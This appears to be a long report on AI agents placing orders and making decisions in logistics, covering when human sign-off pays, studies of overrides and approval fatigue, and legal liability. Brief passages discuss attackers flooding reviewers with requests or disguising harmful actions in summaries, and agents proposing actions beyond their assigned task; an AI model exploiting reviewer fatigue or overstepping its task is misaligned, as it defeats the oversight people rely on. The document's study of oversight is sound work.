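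Walmart has let software agree on contract terms with suppliers. Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues described the first trial in *Harvard Business Review* in 2022. A chatbot made by Pactum negotiated with 89 suppliers of goods and services that Walmart's Canadian business used itself rather than resold. It reached agreement with 64% of them, in 11 days on average, and obtained savings of about 1.5% and longer payment terms. Walmart decided beforehand what the chatbot could trade, for example a change in payment terms for a discount. Walmart's buyers kept the large contracts and handed over little of their existing work, because they had rarely had time to negotiate with these suppliers. DeWitt worked for Walmart, so the article isn't an independent evaluation.

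That trial took place before companies began using LLM agents, which can make offers that nobody scripted. A company that replaced the chatbot with an LLM would need to guard against loss-making contracts like those Liang and Xu's weakest models accepted.

Amazon introduced Project Eluna in October 2025 to advise warehouse managers, who could ask it, for example, where to move staff to prevent a bottleneck. The Eluna agent in Amazon's later research paper also takes some actions itself, such as opening maintenance tickets and ordering workers to remove stock, and passes unfamiliar requests to staff. A person sees the conveyor or the stock soon after the agent acts, so many mistakes lead only to a wasted trip. Amazon's own researchers produced the accuracy figures for this agent.

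### What a mistake costs

Sign-off is worth paying for when it prevents more damage than it costs. Suppose an agent gets 2% of its actions wrong, and an employee who costs $30 an hour would catch every mistake:

| | Moving stock | Paying invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per day | 500 | 50 |
| Mistakes per day | 10 | 1 |
| Cost of each mistake | $4 | $1,000 |
| Daily cost of mistakes | $40 | $1,000 |
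| Time to check each action | 1 minute | 2 minutes |
| Daily cost of checking | $250 | $50 |

Checking every stock movement would cost about six times as much as the mistakes. Checking the invoices would cost $50 and save $1,000, so it would still break even if the employee caught only one mistake in twenty.

Most of the difference comes from how hard the action is to undo. A worker can put a misplaced pallet back in a few minutes. Once a payment has left the bank, the company may need the recipient's cooperation to recover it. A promise to a customer is also hard to undo, because the customer may already have acted on it. If the café chain hears that its filters will arrive at 11 a.m., it may turn down an offer from another supplier.

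Companies can also use the amount of money involved to determine which decisions of the same type need approval, as with the late-truck agent's $300 limit. If the limit is low enough, a mistake in even a financial decision can cost less than checking the decision would.

Data corrections are harder to classify. They are easy to reverse, which may explain why agents so often make them without approval, but a wrong correction can go unnoticed until it has caused another mistake. Suppose the inventory position for coffee filters is 237 cartons and an agent "corrects" it to 327. The reorder rule should place an order at once. Instead, it waits until the recorded figure has fallen to 237, when the true figure is:

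237 − 90 = 147 cartons

At 40 cartons a day, the remaining cartons last less than four days. Delivery takes five days, so the shelf is empty for more than a day. The agent never placed an order, and the rule worked exactly as its planner specified.

Freight classification carries a similar risk. C.H. Robinson's agent classifies about 2,000 shared-truck shipments a day, and the class affects each shipment's price. The company says misclassified freight leads to delays and new invoices, so a mistake may not appear until after the goods have moved.

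Finding such mistakes requires a record of what the agent did, but according to Zorz, only 49% of organisations can audit every action their agents take. If the 70% that let agents act without sign-off were drawn from the same group of organisations, at least 21% of that group do so without being able to audit every action.

Some companies automate decisions about money on a large scale. Alibaba's ordering model commits the company to purchases of more than 100,000 products, and C.H. Robinson's quoting agent makes price commitments to customers all day. These decisions are frequent, so people can compare many of them with their results, and each is small relative to the company's total business.

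Frequency matters because it takes many examples to show that an agent is reliable. If an agent makes 300 proposals in a row without a mistake, a company can be about 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below 1%, provided that future cases resemble past ones and somebody can recognise a mistake. C.H. Robinson handles 300 emailed truckload orders in less than an hour and a half, whereas it would take more than 12 years to collect 300 examples of a decision that comes up twice a month.

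Employees at C.H. Robinson give the agents a lot of feedback at first and become less involved over time, according to NAM's *AI Supercharges Supply Chain Management at C.H. Robinson*. This approach suits quotes and routine orders, but a company may never see enough port closures or losses of major suppliers to know when employees can stop checking the agents' decisions.

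## What is left for people to do, and does their checking help?

When an agent places routine orders without approval, planners spend less time on individual orders and more on the system that places them. They set its limits, handle the cases it refers to them, check its records and stop it when something goes wrong. All of this assumes that people can recognise a bad decision. Studies show that employees who can override software sometimes do recognise one, but that their changes sometimes cost more than they save.

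### The planner's new working day

Suppose a planner used to approve 200 orders a day. An agent now places 190 of them and sends the planner the other 10, which exceed a spending cap or involve something unfamiliar. One supplier may have offered a different size of coffee filter, and another may have stopped answering emails. These 10 are harder than average because the agent handles the easy ones. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a 2026 study of developers who work with coding agents, most participants found supervision demanding even when their workload fell.

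People also supervise agents at different stages. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of software practitioners, describes some who set constraints in advance, some who follow the agent as it works and some who review the result afterwards. How closely they supervise depends on risk, trust, the importance of the task and time pressure. In logistics, time pressure is probably worst during a disruption, when the agent's decisions most need checking.

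When a decision does need a person, a yes-or-no button may not be enough. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two kinds of pause in Amazon Web Services' software for building agents. In one, the person only confirms the proposed action. In the other, the person takes over and can change the details or add information. A planner who knows that a supplier's factory is about to close for a holiday needs the second kind, so that they can increase the order.

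Checking records afterwards is easy to neglect. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents did.

Stopping the system requires another way to place orders. If the planner pauses the agent at noon with 100 orders left, placing them by hand at three minutes each takes five hours. The old reorder rule is a good fallback because it can run without anyone's judgement while engineers repair the agent.

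### When overrides made money

Retailers let employees overrule ordering and stocking software long before language models, usually because employees may know something the software doesn't. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) tested this at a retailer of replacement car parts. Its merchants, who manage the product range, could override a data-driven tool when deciding which products to remove from local stock.

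On average, their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. Overrides lowered profitability for mature and declining products but raised it for products whose sales were still growing.

A likely reason is that a new part has a short sales history. A merchant who talks to garages may know that a recent car model has started to need new brake sensors, while the software has data on only a handful of sales. For a part that has sold for 15 years, the data already contain most of what the merchant knows. A company that abolished overrides based on their average effect would lose the gains on new products, so it would do better to allow overrides only for those products.

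Employees can also improve on software that optimizes for too narrow a goal. Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, studied 19,417 product-store combinations in five supermarkets. Store managers received automated order advice but consistently moved orders from busy days to quieter ones.

To see why this might help, suppose the software recommends 100 cases for Thursday and 300 for Friday, but staff can shelve only 200 a day. On Friday evening, 100 cases are still in the back room while shelves are empty. If a manager moves 100 cases from Friday to Thursday, staff have 200 to shelve each day. The store holds those cases a day longer, so the change appears to be a mistake if the software counts only the cost of stock.

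Van Donselaar and colleagues conclude that the managers improved on the advice by considering the work of handling goods in the store and the extra sales from fuller shelves, both of which the advice left out. This evidence is weaker than that from the car-parts experiment because it comes from regressions on the stores' records rather than a trial.

The researchers then built a method that learned from the managers' changes and adjusted the automated advice in the same way. It spread the handling work more evenly than the managers did, with about the same amount of stock. The managers had found a real fault in the software, but they no longer needed to correct each order once the software included their knowledge.

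### When packers choose a bigger box

On Alibaba's packing line, an algorithm tells workers which box to use and in what order to put the items in. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that overall these departures made packing slower.

The researchers distinguish two causes of deviations. In an information deviation, the worker finds a better solution by using information the algorithm lacks, for example that a padded jacket squashes flat. In a complexity deviation, the worker can't or won't carry out the instruction exactly. If six items fit the small box in only one arrangement, a worker may try twice, give up and fetch a larger box.

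Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages beforehand. Forcing workers to obey the original instructions would not have made the difficult arrangement any easier. Alibaba then randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the old one. Among the targeted packages, the new algorithm reduced the share that workers moved to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8%, and reduced average packing time by 4.5%.

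Miller (2020) reports in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* that the change could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year. But workers still rejected almost a quarter of the targeted instructions, so the model accounted for only some of their reasons.

### When managers refuse the software's advice

An override can also benefit the person who makes it. Amazon is testing software that moves warehouse employees between work areas as the number of packages changes. According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time*, one tool rechecks staffing about every three minutes. Internal documents projected savings of nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year, but Amazon calls these figures inaccurate.

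Many managers ignored the recommendations or asked engineers to turn off the automatic controls, according to IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider investigation. Soon after Amazon first tested enforcement, one manager asked for it to stop and promised to explain later. A product manager turned enforcement off within minutes.

Some of the managers' reasons resemble the information deviations at Alibaba. Managers complained that the software reacted too strongly to brief dips in volume and took people away from urgent work. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* adds a complaint that the software ignored differences between employees. Other reasons were less helpful to the company, such as wanting extra people to protect the productivity of a manager's own area. Amazon's documents also describe managers who overstaffed areas and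 hid hours by editing time records.

The data don't show whether a manager who keeps 12 people has a good reason for it. Amazon's documents conclude that advice alone isn't enough and that the company can't measure the algorithm's accuracy unless managers follow it. One planning document, quoted in Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs*, calls enforcement "our highest-leverage mechanism".

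Amazon is right about the measurement problem, because nobody can see how the shift would have gone with 10 people. But the company could solve it without permanent enforcement by allowing overrides on a random half of shifts and comparing the results, including late packages, injuries and labour hours. It would also learn which overrides are worth keeping.

Amazon rejects the premise of the investigation. It says that the test covers a small number of US warehouses, that the messages came from a few managers and that managers still make the final staffing decisions.

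BloombergQuint reports that in spring 2019 the company's executives told managers at one warehouse to rely on a staffing program called AutoFlow, even when they expected it to go wrong, so that it could learn. AutoFlow too overreacted at first to modest changes, and the head of the shipping department believed that the department's own staff would have done better. Managers in 2026 made much the same complaint about newer software.

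### Approval by habit

The merchants and store managers chose to step in, whereas a reviewer who must approve a long queue of proposals has to stay attentive even though nearly all of them are fine. Most of the recent research on this problem concerns people who supervise coding agents.

*Looks Fine to Me*, a 2026 study of oversight, gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an agent. The agent's work was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes contained a silent defect, meaning a fault with no obvious signs. The researchers recorded what participants did, where they looked and how confident they felt. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran only general checks that could not have exposed the fault, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

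Ordering has silent defects too. Suppose a supplier starts selling coffee filters in boxes of 12 cartons, and the agent orders 240 boxes. A planner who has seen "240" every week may check the supplier and the date, then approve the order without checking the unit, the only detail that would reveal the mistake. The warehouse then receives 240 × 12 = 2,880 cartons, enough for 72 days.

Showing the reviewer everything the agent did may not help much. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies with an agent that operates a computer. Participants who saw a long list of its steps with summaries in between missed small errors that had large effects. A planner would probably do better with one line showing that an order is 12 times the usual size.

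Many people stop approving every action as they gain experience. In Anthropic's figures for its coding agent, Claude Code, new users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and The Decoder reports that this share rises with experience. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to the text of Anthropic's study reposted by The Greek Courier (2026). Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when needed.

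These figures are encouraging, but they don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, developers who watched the agent and interrupted it reviewed its approval requests less closely, so a company that wants both kinds of supervision may not get them from the same person.

People can get so used to requests that they approve them without looking, a problem usually called approval fatigue. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity consider it a central weakness of approving actions one by one. Google DeepMind expects attackers to exploit it, for example by causing a flood of requests or by making a harmful action look harmless in the summary. A dishonest carrier would be more likely to sell a planner an unnecessary express van if the planner had already handled dozens of requests that afternoon.

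Fatigue can also mislead software that learns from its users. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against treating repeated approval as a preference. For example, an agent might stop asking a planner about a supplier after 50 approved orders, even if the planner had approved them without checking.

### Checking fewer decisions

When reviewers have limited attention, checking everything can catch fewer mistakes than checking a selection. *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a 2026 study, finds that safety is highest when an agent sends a person only some of its actions for review. This result comes from a model of how reviewers tire, not from an experiment with people.

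Suppose an agent places 200 orders a day and gets two wrong. A planner who checks all 200 grows tired and notices only 20% of mistakes. A planner who checks the 50 riskiest orders notices 60%, and those 50 contain 80% of the mistakes:

check all 200 orders = 2 × 20% = 0.4 mistakes caught a day

check the riskiest 50 = 2 × 80% × 60% = 0.96 mistakes caught a day

The planner catches more than twice as many mistakes with a quarter of the checks. This depends on choosing the right 50 orders to check, and the planner misses mistakes in orders that look ordinary.

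A second model can help choose which actions a person checks. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares three ways to decide what an agent may do: a person approves every action, a model refers only some actions to the person, or the system applies four rules the user wrote beforehand. While preparing the study, the researchers had a model sort 18 actions. It allowed 8 and referred 10 to the user, including all 7 that went beyond the assigned task. That is 44% fewer requests than if the user had to approve every action. The user would still have to refuse those seven, and 18 actions are far too few to show how reliable such a filter would be.

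Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon planned "controlled friction" for software changes to the most critical parts of its online shop, and that changes made with AI help now get more scrutiny.

### When a review pays for itself

The earlier comparison of stock movements with invoices assumed that an employee catches every mistake. Real reviewers miss some, so in the simplest version a review pays when:

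error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > cost of a review

Suppose the agent gets 1% of its orders wrong, a planner catches 60% of those errors, and each review costs $3 of the planner's time.

| Loss per error | Average saving per review | Does a $3 review pay? |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | 1% × 60% × $400 = $2.40 | No |
| $500 | 1% × 60% × $500 = $3 | Breaks even |
| $5,000 | 1% × 60% × $5,000 = $30 | Yes |

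This leaves out two costs. Orders wait while the planner is busy, and the planner sometimes changes an order that was right. Suppose the delay costs $2 per order on average, and the planner wrongly changes 3% of correct orders, at a loss of $200 each. The full cost of a review is then:

$3 + $2 + 99% × 3% × $200 = $10.94

The break-even loss rises from $500 to about $1,820. If a typical mistake costs $1,500, a review saves $9, which is enough to pass the simple test but not the fuller one.

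More than half of the $10.94 comes from wrong overrides, even though the planner rarely makes them. In 10,000 orders, the planner catches 60 of the 100 mistakes but spoils 297 of the 9,900 good orders. Reviewers of a fairly accurate system routinely face this imbalance, which may be one reason the car-parts merchants lost money on products the software already handled well.

The share of errors caught matters just as much. With a $5,000 loss, the planner has to catch at least 22% of mistakes for the review to pay for itself. If habit reduces that share to 10%, the average saving is only $5. A tired planner may also spend less time on each order and change fewer good ones, so the true threshold is probably somewhat lower than 22%.

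Most companies probably don't know what share of mistakes their reviewers catch, because a missed mistake looks like a correct order until the goods arrive. A company can estimate this share by adding known mistakes to the review queue and removing them before they reach a supplier. If a planner catches 30 out of 50, the estimate is 60%, with a margin of about 14 percentage points either way.

### When many orders go wrong at once

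The break-even rule uses averages and treats each mistake as separate. But software can repeat one mistake across a whole catalogue, and such correlated errors change the calculation. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca) describes a pricing fault that set thousands of products at £0.01 and cost many small vendors up to £100,000 each.

The agent described earlier, which places 200 orders a day with a 1% error rate and a loss of $400 per error, loses an average of 200 × 1% × $400 = $800 a day. According to the table, reviewing every order isn't worthwhile. But the mistakes could all come together, so that every order is right on 99 days out of 100 and all 200 are wrong on the remaining day. The error rate would still be 1%, but the bad day would cost $80,000. That could put a small company out of business, a risk the average doesn't take into account.

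Checking a few orders now saves far more than it costs. If the company holds each day's orders until a planner has looked at 10 of them, the reviews cost $30. On the bad day, all 10 are wrong, and noticing one is enough to stop the other 190. Even if the planner has only a 60% chance of recognising the fault, the check saves an average of 60% × $800 = $480 a day.

Having the planner review more orders would add little, because a planner who misses the fault in 10 orders will probably miss it in the next 190. An automatic comparison of today's total with last week's might catch it. Real agents make both isolated mistakes and mistakes that repeat across many orders, so a company needs to know how often an agent's errors occur together, which an overall accuracy figure doesn't show.

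### What managers say about jobs

If software places most orders and people check only some, a company may need fewer planners. So far, though, managers more often report that AI has changed employees' tasks than that it has reduced headcount. In the 2026 survey by MIT and Mecalux, 56% of organisations said AI had mainly shifted employees towards higher-value tasks, according to Maritime Logistics Professional, while 11% reported a smaller headcount and 9% a larger one. In the same survey, 73% were training warehouse-floor staff in new skills and 61% were creating technical roles.

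In the previous edition, over half of the organisations surveyed had increased their workforce after adopting AI, according to Interlake Mecalux's *A study by MIT and Mecalux reveals that 60% of warehouses*. The fall to 9% within a year is more likely to come from a difference in the survey questions than from a change in the industry. A growing company hires for many reasons, and only some of its managers would name AI as the cause.

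Expectations are gloomier. In a Gartner (2026) survey of 509 supply chain leaders, conducted between July and October 2025, 55% expected agentic AI to reduce the need for entry-level hiring, and 51% expected it to reduce the overall workforce. Both surveys could be right, since a company can move its current staff to other work and later stop replacing people who leave, which avoids layoffs but leaves fewer jobs for young people.

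The effects also differ between jobs. Alibaba's remaining buyers each had far fewer products to manage. C.H. Robinson's order agent saves 600 hours a day, equal to the working days of 75 people, but it is unclear from this figure whether those people left or took on other tasks. For dispatchers, who assign loads and follow up with drivers, an agent may make the routine phone calls and leave them to handle calls with angry people.

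### What changes on the warehouse floor

The phrase "higher-value tasks" comes from managers, who answered both surveys. Research on warehouse workers gives a different view, particularly where software sets the pace. According to a December 2024 investigation by the US Senate HELP Committee, Amazon limits the time workers can take on each task and between tasks. The company tracks both every day, and the committee says it disciplines people for moving too slowly, "creating a culture of fear".

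*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) draws on two years of ethnographic research (close observation and conversation) on Amazon's warehouses to examine how workers respond to labour tracking, imposed productivity rates and managers' interventions.

Neither account is about LLM agents, and both concern a single company, so they don't refute the MIT and Mecalux figures. A company could give its planners more interesting work while holding its pickers to a stricter pace, and a survey question about the main effect on employees would record only one of these changes.

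The pace of work also affects how well people can check the software. When Amazon's ticket agent orders the removal of expired stock, the worker who inspects the items may be the last person able to spot a mistake. If software allowed 8 seconds per item and questioning a strange instruction took 30, each question would use up the time allowed for almost four items. Unless the company excused that time, the worker would have a good reason to follow the instruction without questioning it.

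### Who learns to handle the exceptions?

The planners who now handle exceptions mostly learned the job by handling routine orders. After approving thousands of them, a planner knows that one supplier always ships late in August and that another rounds up to full pallets. If an agent takes over the routine orders and the company hires fewer junior planners, the company may later struggle to replace its senior ones.

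Supply chain leaders seem aware of this. In Gartner's survey, 86% agreed that agentic AI will require new ways of developing future talent. Gartner (2026) later advised companies to prepare their teams to oversee and improve AI systems. But each company has an incentive to leave the training to others, because an experienced planner can move to a competitor that didn't pay for the training.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a 2026 paper on weakening oversight, proposes that employees regularly do the underlying task without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted work. It also proposes that no one approve an action they benefit from. For instance, a junior planner might set 50 orders by hand every Friday before seeing the agent's proposals. At three minutes each, this would take two and a half hours a week. A senior planner could then discuss with the junior where the orders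 and the proposals differ most.

But practice at setting quantities may not be the most useful part of this training. Experienced managers do about as well as students in the Beer Game, so years of ordering don't seem to stop people from ordering the same stock twice. The store managers and car-parts merchants added value when they knew how much their staff could shelve or which products were about to sell. Junior planners can learn such things from suppliers, drivers and warehouse staff, if they still talk to them after agents take over the emails and phone calls.

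## Who is responsible when nobody signed off?

Software can't own money or appear in court, so a person or a company has to answer for its harmful decisions. Who is responsible depends on the harm. Contract law covers an order that is ten times too large, while different rules apply when a robot injures a worker or when software disciplines staff.

### An order for 2,400 cartons

Suppose a warehouse needs 240 cartons of coffee filters at $6 each, but its agent orders 2,400. The supplier's software accepts the order within seconds. The warehouse now owes $14,400 instead of $1,440, for enough filters to last 60 days.

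In most of the United States, the warehouse can't escape the contract merely because nobody approved the order. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* reports that every state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999). Section 14, which appears in the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, allows two companies' programs to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule that also covers New York.

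These rules remove only one objection to the contract. According to a document from the Alaska Legislature, the Act is not a general contracting statute. Ordinary contract law still determines whether the companies agreed and what happens after a mistake.

Section 10 of the Act covers some mistakes. Its official comments give a very similar example, in which a buyer wants 100 widgets but the buyer's system changes the order to 1,000. Suppose the warehouse and the supplier had agreed to confirm any order above 500 cartons. If the warehouse followed this procedure and the supplier did not, the warehouse could cancel an order that the procedure would have caught.

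The Act also protects a person who makes a mistake while ordering from a website. That person can cancel the order if the site gave them no chance to correct the mistake, they act promptly, and they haven't benefited from the goods. The warehouse can't use this right because its software made the mistake.

The remaining defense is the general law of mistake, under which American courts can release a company from a contract it made by mistake if the other side had reason to know of the mistake, or if enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. But they won't release a company that had accepted the risk of a mistake, and the supplier would argue that the warehouse accepted it by letting an agent order unsupervised.

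### What the supplier should have noticed

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2025) adopted newer rules, the *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, in July 2024, but they have no legal force until a country enacts them.

Under the Model Law, an automated system's action is attributed to whoever uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another method. This holds even if the result was unexpected. Courts can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. In the coffee filter case, the answer to all three is the warehouse, even if another company runs the model.

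Under an optional article, the supplier can't rely on the order if the warehouse could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew or should have known that the warehouse didn't expect it. A supplier that has shipped 240 cartons every week for two years should probably notice an order for 2,400, but a new supplier has no earlier orders to compare it with.

If the warehouse knew that agents sometimes place extreme orders, as experiments have repeatedly found, it may find it harder to show that it could not have foreseen the order. A vendor's warning that its agent can make mistakes might therefore weaken the warehouse's case.

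### Agents whose choices nobody could predict

If a planner wrote 240 into a reorder rule, an order for 2,400 is clearly an error. When an agent chooses the quantity, nobody intended a particular number. The agent may have ordered more because, for example, the supplier's email offered a discount. The order might then be a bad decision rather than a mistake, and a bad decision doesn't usually release a company from a contract.

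The comments to the 1999 Act address part of this problem. They treat a program as a tool of the company that uses it, but they also allow for programs that learn from experience and act autonomously, and leave it to the courts to adapt the law to them.

It is also unclear what the supplier "knew" if only its software saw the order. Singapore's highest court faced a similar question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A fault on a cryptocurrency exchange had led programs to trade at about 250 times the market price. The court looked at what the programmer knew and intended, and held that the trades were valid contracts. But those programs were deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produced the same outputs. A developer who builds an agent on an LLM can't foresee its individual orders in the same way.

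UNCITRAL considered a rule for inferring a company's state of mind from how its system was designed and used, but left the question to judges.

Companies can settle much of this in advance by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers standard terms, though it is a working draft that the European Law Institute has not yet approved. A warehouse and its supplier could also agree that no order above 500 cartons is binding until a person confirms it. A spending cap in the warehouse's own software doesn't have the same effect, because if the cap fails, a supplier who didn't know about it can probably still enforce the order.

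The warehouse might try to recover its loss from the agent's vendor. The Model Law doesn't affect such claims. They depend largely on the contract between the two companies, and software vendors commonly limit what they will pay.

### A robot injures a worker

Suppose a driverless truck in a French warehouse turns into an aisle and breaks a picker's ankle. The truck's manufacturer had to meet European safety rules before selling it. Until 19 January 2027, those rules come from the 2006 Machinery Directive. The Machinery Regulation (European Union, 2026, updated text) replaces it the next day.

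The regulation has a special category for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. An independent body must assess these components, because manufacturers can't certify them on their own. This gives manufacturers a legal reason to keep the brake separate from the learned software. A learned route planner stays outside the category if a conventional laser scanner stops the truck, but a learned model that detects people and triggers the brake may fall within it.

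The category's scope is uncertain because the regulation's annexes don't define "self-evolving". The term clearly fits a model that keeps learning in the warehouse, but less so one that the manufacturer froze before selling the truck.

Autonomous machines must stay within their defined task and movement space. Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings in a way that could create danger, even while it is learning. Safety software must record data about its safety-related decisions, which must remain available for a year.

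The regulation requires autonomous mobile machines to have, where relevant, a supervisory function that shows a remote supervisor what the machine is doing and alerts them when they need to step in. The supervisor can only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to run if the function is off. The regulation does not require a person to approve each movement, which would be impractical for a truck that has to brake within a fraction of a second.

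This is human-on-the-loop oversight. The regulation takes some account of human limits by requiring designers to minimise monitoring that needs long concentration. The machine must also protect people by itself, either by working in an enclosed zone surrounded by guards or sensors, or by detecting nearby people and obstacles.

The EU's AI Act would have added a second set of requirements for AI that performs safety functions in machines. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moves these requirements into machinery law. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), manufacturers should in principle need only one assessment. The new AI requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

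The same amendment clarifies that software used only for efficiency or automation does not perform a safety function. It can still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, so the manufacturer needs to show that the truck stays safe when the route planner produces a bad route.

### Standards for arms and trucks

Technical standards turn these general duties into figures engineers can test. For industrial robot arms, the main standard is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Its first part covers the robot and its second part covers the complete installation (ISO, 2025). IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports that the EU listed both parts on 7 September 2026. Manufacturers who follow them can now presume they meet the legal requirements the standards cover. The EU listed them under the outgoing directive, so it may need to list them again for manufacturers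 to have the same benefit under the new regulation.

The standard's default for a protective stop, which halts the robot when a sensor detects someone, is performance level d. That means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, the same target as in the earlier testing example. Designers can choose a different level if they justify it with a fuller risk assessment. For robot arms that may touch people, the standard limits force and pressure. It distinguishes between a person's hand being clamped against a surface and a person's arm being pushed but free to move away.

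Driverless trucks have their own standard, ISO 3691-4, whose current edition dates from 2023. It covers the truck and the area where it works, including how the truck detects people and places where people have too little room to step aside. Both standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer that ignores them has to prove in some other way that its machine is safe.

### Who pays for the injury?

The national scheme for workplace accidents would normally compensate the picker, who would not have to prove that the employer was at fault. A separate claim against the truck's manufacturer could cover losses the scheme leaves out.

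The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) updates the rules for such claims. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and holds manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved forward by one day. A truck that entered the market before then stays under the 1985 rules, even if the accident happens in 2030.

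The old rules suited products that stay the same after sale. Under the new ones, courts can consider a product's ability to keep learning. A manufacturer that controls the software can also be liable for a defect that a later update introduces. A warehouse that substantially modifies the truck can become liable as a manufacturer, and so can a company that, like Amazon, builds robots for its own use.

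The picker still has to prove that the truck was defective and caused the injury, but the new rules ease this burden, according to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if one is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

People generally have three years to bring a claim, but the Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to keep safety data for only one year, and only for the authorities. If a picker sues after 18 months, the record of the truck's decision may no longer exist.

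The directive compensates only natural persons. It therefore can't help the warehouse that bought 2,160 cartons too many.

### Software that assigns and disciplines staff

Suppose software decides that a picker is too slow, moves them to heavier work and later dismisses them. The EU's AI Act classifies some of this software as high-risk. The category covers AI used for decisions about promotion, dismissal and working conditions, for monitoring and evaluating performance, and for assigning tasks based on a person's behaviour or traits.

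An ordinary warehouse management system that gives the next task to the nearest worker is therefore probably outside the high-risk category. Amazon managers complained that the company's staffing software ignored differences between employees. A company in Europe that fixed that fault by assigning people according to their past speed could turn a lightly regulated tool into a high-risk one.

Employers that use high-risk systems must appoint competent people to oversee them, keep logs for at least six months and inform workers beforehand. The overseers must be able to override or stop the system, but they don't have to approve every decision. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 in fields including employment, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

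Even then, a system already on the market will be exempt until its design changes significantly. An employer could buy another copy of the unchanged system in 2028 without triggering the new duties. LLM agents may not stay exempt for long if their developers keep redesigning them.

An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already covers the dismissal. Since May 2018, Article 22 has given people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. One exception is when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the worker can still ask for human intervention and contest the result.

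A token human review does not satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court considered the claims of Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found little evidence that their involvement was more than symbolic.

The EU's Platform Work Directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close the account of someone who finds work through a digital platform, as many couriers do. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put this into national law. Most warehouse employees don't work through a platform, so the directive doesn't protect them.

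American law gives workers less protection from automated dismissal. Most US employees work "at will", so employers can dismiss them without giving a reason. When Luna, the agent running the San Francisco shop, dismissed an employee for lateness, the employer was legally responsible, but no general rule required a manager to make the decision. In 2025, California's legislature passed a bill that would have restricted employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people, but the governor vetoed it.

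Several states regulate the quotas instead. Since January 2022, large warehouses in California have had to tell workers their quotas in writing and can't enforce a quota that prevents workers from taking breaks or using the toilet. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have similar laws.

If software expects 300 items an hour and counts every minute, a worker who spends six minutes going to the toilet has to pick at a rate of 333 an hour for the remaining 54 minutes. These laws apply the same way whether a manager or a learned model set the quota.

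From January 2027, California's privacy rules will require many companies to notify workers before using technology that replaces human judgement in decisions such as assigning work or dismissing people.

### Where the law requires a person

The table compares the main rules for decisions in warehouses and logistics.

| Decision | What a person must do | What the company must record or disclose | Applies from |
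|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering stock or choosing a route | Nothing | Nothing specific to automated decisions | – |
| Moving a driverless truck (EU) | Supervise it where relevant, with the power to stop it | Data on safety decisions, for one year | 20 January 2027 |
| Evaluating staff or assigning tasks by individual behaviour (EU) | Oversee the system, with the power to override it | Logs, for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
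| Dismissing an employee by software alone (EU) | Intervene on request, if an exception allows the decision at all | The logic involved | 25 May 2018 |
| Closing a platform courier's account (EU) | Make the decision | Written reasons | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| Setting a warehouse quota (California) | Nothing | The quota, in writing | 1 January 2022 |

Only the rule for couriers clearly requires a person to make every decision. For stock and routes, the law regulates the result but mostly not how a company reaches it. If a route planner schedules 12 hours of driving for someone who may legally drive for nine, the transport company has broken the rules on drivers' hours. The Model Law applies the same principle to contracts, so a company can't excuse a breach by blaming its software.

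### Sign-off or liability?

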